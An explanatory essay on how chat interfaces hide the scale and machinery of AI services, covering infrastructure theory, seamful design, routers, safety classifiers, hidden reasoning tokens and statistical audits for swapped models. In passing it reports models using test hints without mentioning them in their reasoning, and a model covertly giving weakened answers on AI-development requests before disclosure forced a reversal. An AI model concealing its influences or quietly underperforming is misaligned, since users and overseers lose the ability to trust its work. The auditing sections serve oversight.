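# How chat interfaces hide the scale of AI systems from users and regulators

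## The claim, and the research on hidden infrastructure behind it

A chat interface (or conversational interface) is a screen or voice service in which a person exchanges turns of ordinary language with an AI system. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. On screen, the exchange looks much like one in a messaging app. The interface doesn't show how the companies that run these systems (the providers) produce the replies. They run the same model for a very large number of customers at once, in data centres full of specialised chips. They also write instructions for the model that users rarely see, and pay people to label data and rate answers.

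Several critics claim that the chat format leads people to picture a single conversation partner, and that people who hold this picture misjudge a large distributed system. Psychologists and designers call such a picture a mental model, meaning a person's working idea of what a system is and how it behaves. To show that this mental model is wrong, a researcher needs some fact that people get wrong, such as how many others the same AI model is answering, or whether a company gave it instructions before the conversation began. To show that the format is to blame, the researcher must also test people who use the same AI model in another way, such as through a search page or a spreadsheet function. If the critics are right, these people should make fewer of the same mistakes. If they make just as many, ordinary ignorance is enough to explain the error.

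"Scale" also needs pinning down, because an argument about hidden scale can slide from one meaning to another without anyone noticing. Five measures are worth keeping apart:

- People served: the number of users, or of messages, in a day or a month.
- Computation: the arithmetic that goes into training a model and into inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Engineers count operations, or tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes.
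- Physical resources: electricity, water, land, chips and buildings.
- Human work: the hours of everyone who builds, corrects and maintains the system, from engineers to contract workers who label text.
- Capability beyond what the chat window shows: what the same model can do when, for instance, a provider runs it as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps and uses tools along the way.

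A system can be large by one of these measures and small by another, and the text box could look the same either way. A small model that runs on people's own phones might serve a hundred million users without using a data centre to produce each reply. A thousand agents working overnight for a single client would use a great deal of computation.

### Two critiques of the chat window

Orlowski's *In Defence of Friction* states the claim in nearly the form given above. Orlowski, a research fellow at the AI institute of the National University of Singapore, takes two pictures of AI, Type A and Type B, from the design theorist Benjamin Bratton. In Type A, AI is almost human. It appears as a servant, a buddy or a secret supervisor, it succeeds when it fits smoothly with human intuition, and the cure for its biases is to make it even more human. In Type B, AI is a mixed collection of sensing and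 signal-processing technologies spread through other complex systems, "more a synthetic rainforest than a robot teddy bear". This picture has no lost humanity to restore, so people who hold it would tackle bias by contesting outputs and setting out several contrasting patterns. The choice of picture therefore changes what people think a remedy would look like.

Orlowski thinks large technology companies and pundits promote Type A, while Type B is closer to the truth and much harder to imagine. Server halls, undersea cables and power grids in many countries make up what the philosopher Timothy Morton calls a hyperobject, a thing so widely spread in time and space that nobody can grasp all of it. The chat window is easier to grasp. Text scrolls out as if someone were typing it, and its speed can pass for speed of thought. The model closes with a friendly offer of more help, and the notice that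 it "can make mistakes" sits in small type that few people will read.

These observations are shrewd, but Orlowski offers no measurements to support them. The text scrolls partly because language models produce output one token at a time, although a provider could hold it back and show it all at once. An experiment could test whether the scrolling makes users imagine a typist.

Orlowski attributes the invisibility of the cables to the way people use tools, not to a conspiracy. The explanation draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote that people stop noticing tools while they work. A writer, for example, forgets the keyboard until a key sticks. Interface designers usually treat such interruptions as failures, but Orlowski proposes "strategic friction", the use of deliberate pauses and reminders to make people notice the tool again. One example is a set of interface sketches by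 Maggie Appleton, in which a language model asks writers questions as they work, such as whether there is evidence for a claim, and leaves them free to ignore it.

This remedy does not match the diagnosis, which is that people cannot picture a planetary system. A question about evidence may help writers check a sentence and stay in charge of the text, but they learn nothing from it about server halls. Friction can correct over-trust without correcting the misjudgment of scale, so researchers who test design changes have to report which of the two they measured.

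Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, a paper for the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They argue that the chatbot is "not a neutral interface choice" and that providers' decision to use it has effects well beyond the interface itself. To show that other choices exist, they cite two powerful AI systems that don't hold conversations: AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and FourCastNet, which predicts weather. Conversation has nonetheless become the standard form of AI for the public since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, half a century after the ELIZA program first showed how readily people credit a chatbot with understanding. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together reached billions of monthly users.

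Ghosh and colleagues describe a causal chain that begins with the design of popular chatbots, which return one apparently complete answer, show little of how the model arrived at it, and take almost no skill to use. The answers therefore seem more authoritative than they are, and people's own judgment weakens. Employers then come to expect heavy use as routine. Investment flows into data centres and chips for chatbots, other kinds of AI become harder to get, and reliance deepens. In their account, individuals eventually lose skills and suffer mental fatigue, while society faces displaced labour, environmental damage and concentrated economic power. They usefully contrast chatbots with older tools. A search engine returns a list of sources that the user has to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas. A chatbot merges those intermediate steps into fluent prose, and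 the question-and-answer form gives people little sign that they may dispute the reply.

The chain is an argument assembled from other people's findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Its later links also depend much less on conversation than its first ones. Ghosh and colleagues grant that data centres push up electricity prices for reasons that are not unique to chatbots, and that badly paid data labelling existed before them. If every provider replaced its chat window with a form, the models would still need the same chips. The start of the chain, where the user gets a single confident answer in conversational form, is specific to chat. This is also where their thesis overlaps with the narrower claim about mental models.

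Like chat interfaces, AlphaFold does not show its users a data centre. Engineers hid machinery behind convenient interfaces long before chatbots existed, and sociologists have studied how such hiding works for more than thirty years.

### When something is infrastructure

In the early 1990s a group of computer scientists, working closely with several biologists, built the Worm Community System to link about 1,400 scientists studying *C. elegans*, a tiny transparent worm, in about 120 laboratories. The software held a genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Two ethnographers, Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, joined the project. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories.

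Most of the biologists said they liked the system and praised how easy it was to use, but most never signed on. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) reports that many turned to Gopher, a simple menu system for fetching documents over the internet, and then to the early Web, though both could do less than the system. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, Star (2002) wrote that the team had underestimated the problems with local infrastructure. In many laboratories, computing meant e-mail and word processing, and the "computer person" was often a student. Some biologists claimed to use the system when they did not, and others demonstrated it for the evaluators and then went back to their familiar tools.

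So even when people sincerely praise an interface that was carefully tested with users, we may learn very little from their praise about their relationship to the system underneath. The same caution applies to high satisfaction scores for a chatbot.

To explain the failure, Star and Ruhleder had to drop the usual idea of infrastructure as something that lies underneath other things, like rails under a train. They point out that a cook uses the water system to make dinner, a plumber repairs it, and a city planner treats it as a variable in a complex equation. It is infrastructure only in relation to what somebody is doing. They therefore ask "when" something is an infrastructure rather than "what" an infrastructure is. As Star puts it, "One person's infrastructure is another's brick wall." For example, the graphics that make the Web easy for a sighted person to use can shut a blind person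 out.

They give eight dimensions by which to recognise infrastructure, and chat services fit all of them.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example from a chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies | An assistant opens inside a word processor, which itself runs on an office network |
| Transparency | It supports a task without anyone having to assemble it afresh | A user asks a question without choosing a server or loading a model |
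| Reach or scope | It extends beyond a single event or site | One model serves a school in Leeds and a law firm in Delhi |
| Learned as part of membership | Members take it for granted, while outsiders have to study it | Regular users know to start a fresh conversation when an old one goes astray |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes habits, and habits shape it | The turn-taking comes from text messaging, and office workers now phrase tasks as prompts |
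| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other tools in a standard way | A shop connects its website to a provider's model through a published programming interface |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of older systems | Replies travel over existing cables, and data centres draw on existing power grids |
| Visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | An error message about heavy demand reminds a user that other people are asking too |

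In this list, "transparency" means that people see through the infrastructure without noticing it. Star, who came from sociology, recalled that it took her a long time to learn what computer scientists meant by "transparent": "It really means opaque!" Regulators use "transparency" in the opposite sense, to mean disclosing how a system works.

In the 2002 article, Star added a ninth property, that people fix infrastructure in modular increments and never from the centre or from an overview. Chat services fit this property badly, at least in their upper layers. A provider can change the model behind all its chat windows at once, while a national power grid can only be replaced gradually. Regulators may also find a single company to question, where researchers studying older infrastructures found many owners.

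Star and Ruhleder also argue that a system becomes invisible infrastructure when people resolve the tension between the local and the global, so that a large standard system supports local habits without strain. The Worm Community System never achieved this because it required equipment and skills that many laboratories lacked. A chat interface achieves it very well because it accepts whatever wording, spelling and language a person uses and replies in kind. If their account is right, users should stop noticing chat sooner than they did almost any earlier computer system, simply because it works, without anyone intending to deceive them.

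To see such a system, researchers have to study it directly instead of studying what it supports. Geoffrey Bowker calls this infrastructural inversion, and Star and Ruhleder compare it to switching the figure and background in a picture. JoAnne Yates, for example, wrote part of the history of American management as a history of the file folder. Bowker and Star did the same for the *International Classification of Diseases*, the list of codes that officials around the world use to fill in death certificates. The list had codes for falls from a car and from a commode, but none for a fall from an elephant. It covered addiction to heroin and to absinthe but left out petrol sniffing, a serious problem among young Aboriginal people in some Australian cities. Governments and aid agencies rely on counts based on these codes, so gaps like these can affect where help goes.

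Applied to chat, an inversion means setting the conversation aside and studying what supports it: the system prompt (the instructions a provider or business customer gives the model before the user's first message), the software that routes each message to a model, the guidelines for the people who rate answers, and the electricity contracts. Star's warning to ethnographers also applies to much writing on AI. She considers it bad fieldwork to find a value built into a list and just shout "ah ha, a bias!" The ethnographer's job is to find out how the list affects people's decisions.

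Most users will never attempt anything like this. The hope that they might still learn about the system rests mainly on the eighth dimension, breakdown, because people notice a server when it goes down. Orlowski's sticking key relies on the same idea, as does any design that interrupts people to teach them.

In *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, Young (2021) distinguishes two views of why a technology works. One is that someone designed and built it well. The other is that people keep it working through maintenance and repair. Young argues that experiencing a failure does little to move anyone from the first view to the second, and recommends that researchers watch ordinary upkeep rather than breakdowns. Young's argument also applies to chat services. An outage shows users that there is a machine somewhere and that it has stopped, but it doesn't show them the engineers on call, the raters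 or the water supply.

Failures are also harder to notice in chat than in the older examples, such as a bridge washing out. A false answer from a language model looks just like a true one, with the same typeface and even tone, and Ghosh and colleagues note that users struggle to spot errors even when the answer comes with references. People may therefore not recognize a chat system's most common failures as breakdowns. If the infrastructure becomes visible only when people notice a failure, they will seldom see it, and mostly during outages, which provide the least evidence about whether to trust an answer.

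### Invisible computers and beautiful seams

While sociologists described how systems disappear, some computer scientists were trying to make them disappear. Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started work on what became known as ubiquitous computing, in which many small computers spread through a building would replace the single machine on a desk. Writing in *Scientific American* in 1991, Weiser complained that personal computers could not make computing "an integral, invisible part of people's lives". In *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993), he wrote that "a good tool is an invisible tool", giving the examples of eyeglasses, which people look through and not at, and a blind man's cane, which lets him feel the street.

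Weiser opposed the idea of a computer that people talk to, so this was not an early argument for the chat window. In the essay, Weiser asked why a computer should be anything like a human being, when aeroplanes are not much like birds. A computer that someone has to converse with, or have a relationship with, is "too much the center of attention". In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) recalls a debate at the MIT Media Lab with Nicholas Negroponte, who looked forward to intelligent agents that would answer every need. An actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers, and Weiser found him fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive. The slides for a 1994 talk, *Building Invisible Interfaces* (Weiser, 1994), list "misplaces trust" among the faults of the computer "idealized as an assistant".

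Weiser's complaint helps to separate two senses of "hidden". Eyeglasses are hidden in the first sense, because the wearer looks through them and sees the street. A chatbot's machinery is also out of sight, but the user sees a character in its place, with a name, a manner and a first-person voice. This substitution is the best reason to suspect that chat distorts people's understanding in a way that a water tap or AlphaFold does not. It also means that the evidence needs careful reading, since a study that finds users ignorant of data centres has shown only that the machinery is hidden in the first sense.

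In the same 1994 slides, Weiser also criticises another fashionable word, "seamless". A seam is a point where the parts of a system meet, change over or fail. He asked whether a seamless building would be one in which people never noticed that they had moved from one place to another, and proposed as a goal "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". In his view, it is easy to make everything the same and hard to let each thing be itself alongside others. The talk returned several times to the practical problem of how much to hide. Wireless bandwidth varies as a person walks about, so he asked whether the software should show the current bandwidth, put it in a separate panel, or let people infer it from the delay. He also asked whether a portable computer should have something like a fuel gauge, or buttons whose colour shows how much power pressing each one uses. One device already in use was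 by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, who had hung eight feet of string from a small motor wired to the office network. Each packet of data gave it a tenth of a turn, so the string wiggled gently most of the time and spun madly when traffic was heavy, and people could tell that the network was busy without reading anything.

In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl wrote that other researchers had taken up the "invisible" half of Weiser's idea and neglected the seams. They quote IBM and the European Union promising seamless systems in Weiser's spirit. Their example of a sensible mixture is the mobile phone. It shows signal strength because a caller can act on that by moving to a window. It doesn't show when one transmitter hands the call to another, because hardly anyone could use that information. They conclude that seamless and seamful design are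 two ends of a continuum, and that neither is always good.

Chalmers and MacColl also report a mistake of their own, in a system they built for an exhibition in Glasgow that let a visitor in the room share the visit with two people online. Ultrasonic sensors tracked the visitor, who carried a handheld computer, and half the readings were off by more than half a metre. The online maps still showed the visitor as a precise point, which jumped about by up to two metres, and the three had trouble working out what the others were looking at until they talked it through. Chalmers and MacColl call this design "excessively seamless" and think a blurred patch would have served people better. They draw from it four policies for showing uncertain information. A pessimistic display shows only what is known to be correct, an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, a cautious one shows the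 uncertainty openly, and an opportunistic one makes use of it. Most chat replies are optimistic displays under this scheme. A line of small print about mistakes does not make them cautious, because the same line appears under every answer and so cannot help anyone tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

*Picking Pockets on the Lawn*, by Barkhuus, Chalmers and colleagues, bears on whether ordinary people can use a seam once they see it. It describes Treasure, a game the researchers designed around gaps in wireless coverage. Two teams of two ran about a large lawn and the adjoining streets, collecting virtual coins shown on a map on their handheld computers. They could pick up coins anywhere but could bank them only inside the wi-fi network, which covered roughly half the area well, and a stronger signal made banking more likely to succeed. As the players moved, their devices measured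 the signal and coloured the map green, yellow or red. Players could also steal unbanked coins from opponents who came within reach.

Nine teams played nine games of 15 minutes each. The four teams that played three times raised their average score from 650 to 684 and then to 733. Thefts rose from 0.9 per person in first games to 5.3 in third games. Without being taught any radio physics, players worked out that a device outside the network showed stale positions, so two people's screens could disagree. Some exploited this to creep up on opponents from behind trees. One woman disliked her first game because she could not tell where the signal was, but after her third she said she felt more in control of what she was doing.

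The trial provides only limited evidence. There were few teams, and none played without the coloured map, so practice alone could explain the higher scores. The players also had a strong reason to learn where the network was, because their coins depended on it, whereas someone asking a chatbot for a recipe has no such reason to learn where the data centre is. Barkhuus and colleagues say that designers should not always show seams, and they leave open whether the approach works outside games. Their account does make it plausible that people can learn a good deal about a hidden system when that knowledge helps them do something they already want to do and they can try several times.

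By 2019, "seamful" and "seamless" design had come to seem like opposing approaches, but Inman and Ribes reviewed the literature and argued that they are not. Hengesbach (2022), in *Undoing Seamlessness*, quotes their definitions. Seamless design stresses "clarity, simplicity, ease of use, and consistency". Seamful design stresses configurability, people's freedom to adapt a system for their own purposes, and the "revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency". A good product may need both, since no system reveals everything. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on showing non-experts the inner workings of language models, Inman and Ribes conclude that the designer has to choose which boundaries to open and which to leave closed. *PatchLens* adds that the designer can make this choice by asking what the user is meant to do once the mechanism is open.

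Researchers have since applied the idea of seams to AI, but changed its meaning. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) defines a seam as a mismatch between the assumptions of the people who design an AI system and the conditions in which other people use it. For example, an assistant designed for native English speakers has such a seam if a hospital gives it to patients who speak little English. A seam in the older sense is a place in the machinery that a provider could mark on a diagram, but a mismatch comes to light only when someone compares the design with real use, which the provider may never have done. Rules that require companies to disclose what they know will therefore reveal seams in the machinery more easily than mismatches.

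### Which seams matter, and to whom

Interfaces normally hide the systems behind them, and this often helps users. Users would not want to choose which data center handles each question, and a full list of parts would make the few useful facts harder to find. Saying that a chat interface hides its system is therefore too weak a criticism to be interesting, because the same is true of every interface that works. To make a stronger criticism, one has to identify a seam between parts of the system, a person who cannot see it, and a decision that would be different if they could.

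Some cases easily pass that test. A student who gets the same answer from two chatbots needs to know whether both run on the same model before counting the match as confirmation. Someone who takes a shopping assistant's advice would want to know if the shop told it which brand to favour. An official whose law applies above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needs that number to determine whether the law covers a model, though it wouldn't help the student.

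Star and Ruhleder's point about cooks and plumbers also applies to data centres. For the person typing, a data centre is infrastructure and effectively does not exist, but the people who live beside it see a large building that uses water and affects their electricity bills. Ghosh and colleagues cite bill increases of $16 and $18 a month in low-income parts of Ohio and western Maryland, and report that Google paused a $200 million project in Santiago, Chile, amid fears for the city's aquifer. These neighbours need no inversion to notice the infrastructure, though they may know nothing about system prompts, and the engineers who write those prompts may never have seen the building.

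No single group is likely to see the whole of such a system, and experience with one part gives no special insight into the others. People can still learn to work across the parts. Vertesi's *Seamful Spaces*, which draws on six years of fieldwork with two scientific teams spread over many sites, describes how researchers handled several ill-matched infrastructures at once and found inventive ways to use the overlaps. But those scientists encountered the boundaries between infrastructures in their daily work. A chat user sees only a text box, so users and regulators have to learn about the infrastructure behind it some other way.

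## What happens between a message and its reply

When a person sends a question to ChatGPT or Claude, a reply begins to appear a few seconds later. In that time, the provider's software builds a much longer document around the question, checks it, picks a model and perhaps fetches some web pages. The model may also write a lot of text that the person never sees. Providers order these steps differently and skip some of them, so the sequence below combines steps from several products documented in 2025 and 2026.

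### What the model reads before the question

A language model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the application resends the earlier turns with each new message. The system prompt usually comes first, and it typically sets a tone, lists things to avoid and describes the tools the model may call. If the product has a memory feature, the application also includes notes from past conversations. The new message comes at the end.

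The screen shows only the user's messages and the replies. If someone alters the system prompt, the user can see only a change in behaviour, and will probably attribute it to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three such incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users could miss a subtler alteration entirely, because every reply might still look normal.

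Some providers publish these instructions. xAI put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, and Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes a general specification of how its models should behave, but this is not the text that ChatGPT receives. Even a published prompt covers only what the provider wrote. A business that builds a product on Claude adds its own instructions, and each user's memory is different. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standpoint of a reply as built up in layers, of which the system prompt is only one. The others are the training text, the tuning, the application and the live conversation.

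### Safety checks that can change the model

Before the main model answers, other software may inspect the request. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests for certain risky tasks, or harmful output from the main model. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, they check every request, including memory, files and search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a classifier, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, for instance, the app reruns the request on the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back.

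The classifiers also catch harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic sets them to react to some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this safety margin much larger for its Claude Fable 5 model than for any earlier launch.

Fable 5 also provides the clearest 2026 case of users not being told that their answers had been weakened. When Anthropic released the model in June, it gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher in the affected field could have run into it every day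 and would have had no way to tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

AI researchers found the paragraph in the system card and objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and changed its approach the next day. In a post of 11 June quoted by WinBuzzer (2026), the company said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The disclosure had told ordinary users almost nothing, but it led to the change because a few specialists read it and objected.

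### The router

A safety classifier moves a request to another model because of risk, while a router does so to balance quality against speed and cost. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions, VentureBeat reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the day and that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" as a result. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

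Users had noticed that the replies were poor, but they could not tell from the chat window that the router was the cause. Two friends comparing their experiences with "GPT-5" might have been using different models.

When it worked, the router helped many people by sending their messages to reasoning models, which few of them had been choosing by hand. According to The Decoder, Altman said that it raised the use of these models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI nevertheless removed automatic switching for users of the free and low-cost Go plans in December 2025, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, while OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience, and both explanations may be true.

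The change also ended a safety feature in which the router sent messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models suited to handle them. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. A user in distress would probably not have noticed when the feature was added or removed.

By the end of October 2026, the model that answered a ChatGPT message depended mostly on the user's plan. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the label "GPT-6" covered both GPT-6 Sol, which ran the four lower thinking levels, and GPT-6 Astra, which ran the Pro level. Free and Go users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, even when they selected "Think" for a hard question. Subscribers on the $200 plan who used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro were moved automatically to GPT-5.6. An attentive user could learn all of this in advance from the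 help page, but the page doesn't mention any label on the reply itself like the one Anthropic uses for its fallbacks.

Providers also replace the default model for everyone at once, and they often announce it. In May 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.5 Instant and let paying users keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues warned in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (2023) that providers may retire models with little notice, and that the model behind a website may differ from the one behind the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. An official who tests a model through the API may therefore be testing a different model from the one the public uses.

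### Tools, and reasoning out of sight

Sometimes the model lacks information it needs, such as today's exchange rate. It then writes a request in a fixed format, and the provider's software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text the model reads. The user may see a short status line and some links, but rarely sees the full text the model received. If the search returns an outdated page, the answer will still be fluent. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "hidden operations" for these steps and for calls to other models.

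Many models also write working notes before they answer. Providers count and bill these notes, called reasoning tokens, as output. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 returned only summaries of them, and Anthropic showed part of them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for hiding the full notes: competitors could train their own models on them, attackers could use them to get round safety measures, and they might reveal private information.

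Anthropic's classifiers block any request that Opus 5 repeat its reasoning word for word. Users may still ask "why did you do that?", but the answer is newly written text. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a model handles a request for an explanation like any other query, so the explanation need not match the process that produced the first answer.

Other developers show more of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, for example, prints it at length, which helps users catch a wrong assumption halfway through a calculation. This record is still partial. It leaves out the arithmetic that produced each token, and it need not include every influence on the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The printed reasoning also leaves out what the router and the classifiers did before the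 model started.

### Writing the reply in a shared batch

The model runs on chips called accelerators, which the provider keeps busy by processing many people's requests together in a batch. One person's text doesn't leak into another's reply, but the other requests can slightly affect the result. Computers round their arithmetic, and the size of the batch can change the order of the operations, so the same question can yield slightly different probabilities for the next word. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that these probabilities kept fluctuating around an average. Most services also choose partly at random among the likely next words. Different answers to the same question therefore don't show that the model has changed.

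Classifiers may check the reply while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply midway, and the user then sees the text break off. If a classifier misses something, the user sees an ordinary reply.

The text then appears with the typing effect that Orlowski objected to. In ChatGPT with GPT-6, a reply may begin while the model is still reasoning and add more detail later, so users can no longer tell from the first words that the hidden work is over.

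### A twenty-word question, counted in tokens

Suppose someone asks, "Is a heat pump or a gas boiler cheaper to run in a draughty terraced house in Wales, and why?" The question has twenty words. The table counts each piece of text once. The figure for reasoning comes from a real request about a different question, given as an example in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). The other numbers are illustrative.

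| Text | Tokens | On the user's screen? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 25 | Yes |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 3,000 | No |
| Stored memory | 300 | Not in the conversation |
| Earlier turns | 1,200 | Yes, further up |
| Web pages from a search | 4,000 | Links only |
| Reasoning | 2,624 | A summary at most |
| The answer | 350 | Yes |
| Total | 11,499 | |

The person typed about one in every 460 tokens in the exchange. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists API prices from 18 September 2026, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the whole exchange would cost about 4.7 cents, more than half of it for the reasoning. The same number of tokens would cost a twentieth as much on the small GPT-6 Luna, and a dishonest reseller could keep the difference by secretly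 serving the smaller model. Chat subscribers don't pay by the token, so they notice the hidden tokens mainly when they reach a usage limit sooner than they expected.

The count grows much faster when the request starts an agent. At each step the model rereads all the text so far, including the instructions, its own notes and the result of each tool call. If the text starts at *B* tokens and each of *n* steps adds *d* more, the model reads *nB* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. For example, if an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, the text is 45,000 tokens long after 20 steps, but the model has read 480,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 nearly quadruples that total, to 1.76 million.

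If the agent also hands parts of the job to five other agents that each take 20 steps, the six together read 2.88 million tokens for one request. Providers temporarily store, or cache, the results of processing the repeated text so that the chips don't have to redo all the work. The user may see only a progress line and a finished report.

### Faults that users noticed

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes, each at a different step of the path above.

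- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the screen look frozen. It explained this in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save computation by clearing old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every later turn as well. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users' allowances probably drained faster because the cache no longer worked properly.
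- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final replies at 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the bug had passed human and automated code reviews. This is Anthropic's own account and nobody outside the company can check it, though much of it is embarrassing enough to be credible. None of the three changes affected the API, so an auditor who monitored Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though the users' complaints were justified.

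Outages reveal less. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) reported errors from the "upstream provider" of GPT-5.3 Codex, a model it offers to programmers, and said it was automatically rerouting traffic. The notice showed that the service depended on another company and that requests could take a different route. Rerouting might mean sending requests to another copy of the same model or to a different model, a difference that would matter to a programmer comparing results.

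Six weeks later, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and none of the companies gave a clear cause. The AI Downside, a small blog, says the problem probably lay with cloud and network suppliers that the companies share. It acknowledges that users leaving one broken service may have overloaded the next, and it offers no evidence to decide between the two explanations. Someone who keeps a second subscription as a backup cannot tell whether both services depend on the same supplier.

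Status pages rarely help explain what happens between a message and its reply. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) mentioned only "a potential issue" and three affected parts of the API. The notice was eight minutes old, so its brevity is understandable. But OpenAI also averages availability across all subscription tiers and models, which can hide a fault that affects only some users.

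### Testing for a changed model from outside

An auditor who suspects that a provider has swapped in a different model could give the model a standard test and compare its score with the published one. This exposes crude substitutions, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why it often misses subtler ones. A quantised model, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely, can score almost as well as the original. A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. And if the provider does not disclose the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, a low score may reflect that setting rather than a different model.

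Better tests compare many replies statistically. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token and which some APIs return on request. They repeatedly send the letter "x" over time and ask for one token in reply. For each candidate token, they average the log probability in an earlier and a later group of samples, then average the gaps between the two groups across tokens. To check whether the resulting gap could be chance, they shuffle all the samples into random groups many times and count how often the gap is at least as large.

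Laboratory tests of this method used 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.878 for an exam-based test and 0.670 for a test that compares the text of replies. Running it hourly costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the exam-based test and $146 for the text comparison.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) from ten companies for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 changes remain unconfirmed, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from a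 new system prompt or new chips. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the numbers the test needs.

Tests that use only text have since become much cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that looks for prompts whose output changes visibly when the model changes slightly. This test costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

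When asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour at random, different language models tend to give different answers. Miao and colleagues use these differences to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. They put five such questions to the service 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 answers per question from a source they trust. A chi-squared test measures the mismatch on each question, and the Cauchy combination formula merges the five results so that a single question with a strong mismatch can count heavily. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost under five cents per audit.

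A changed system prompt can set off the test even when the model is the same, and asking more questions won't help an auditor tell from the text alone which of the two has changed. The test also needs a trusted source for comparison, so it is well suited to checking resellers against the original provider. ChatGPT users already have the official service and can compare it only with the same service at an earlier date. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another sensitive test, but the auditor needs a private copy of the model, which rules out most leading commercial models.

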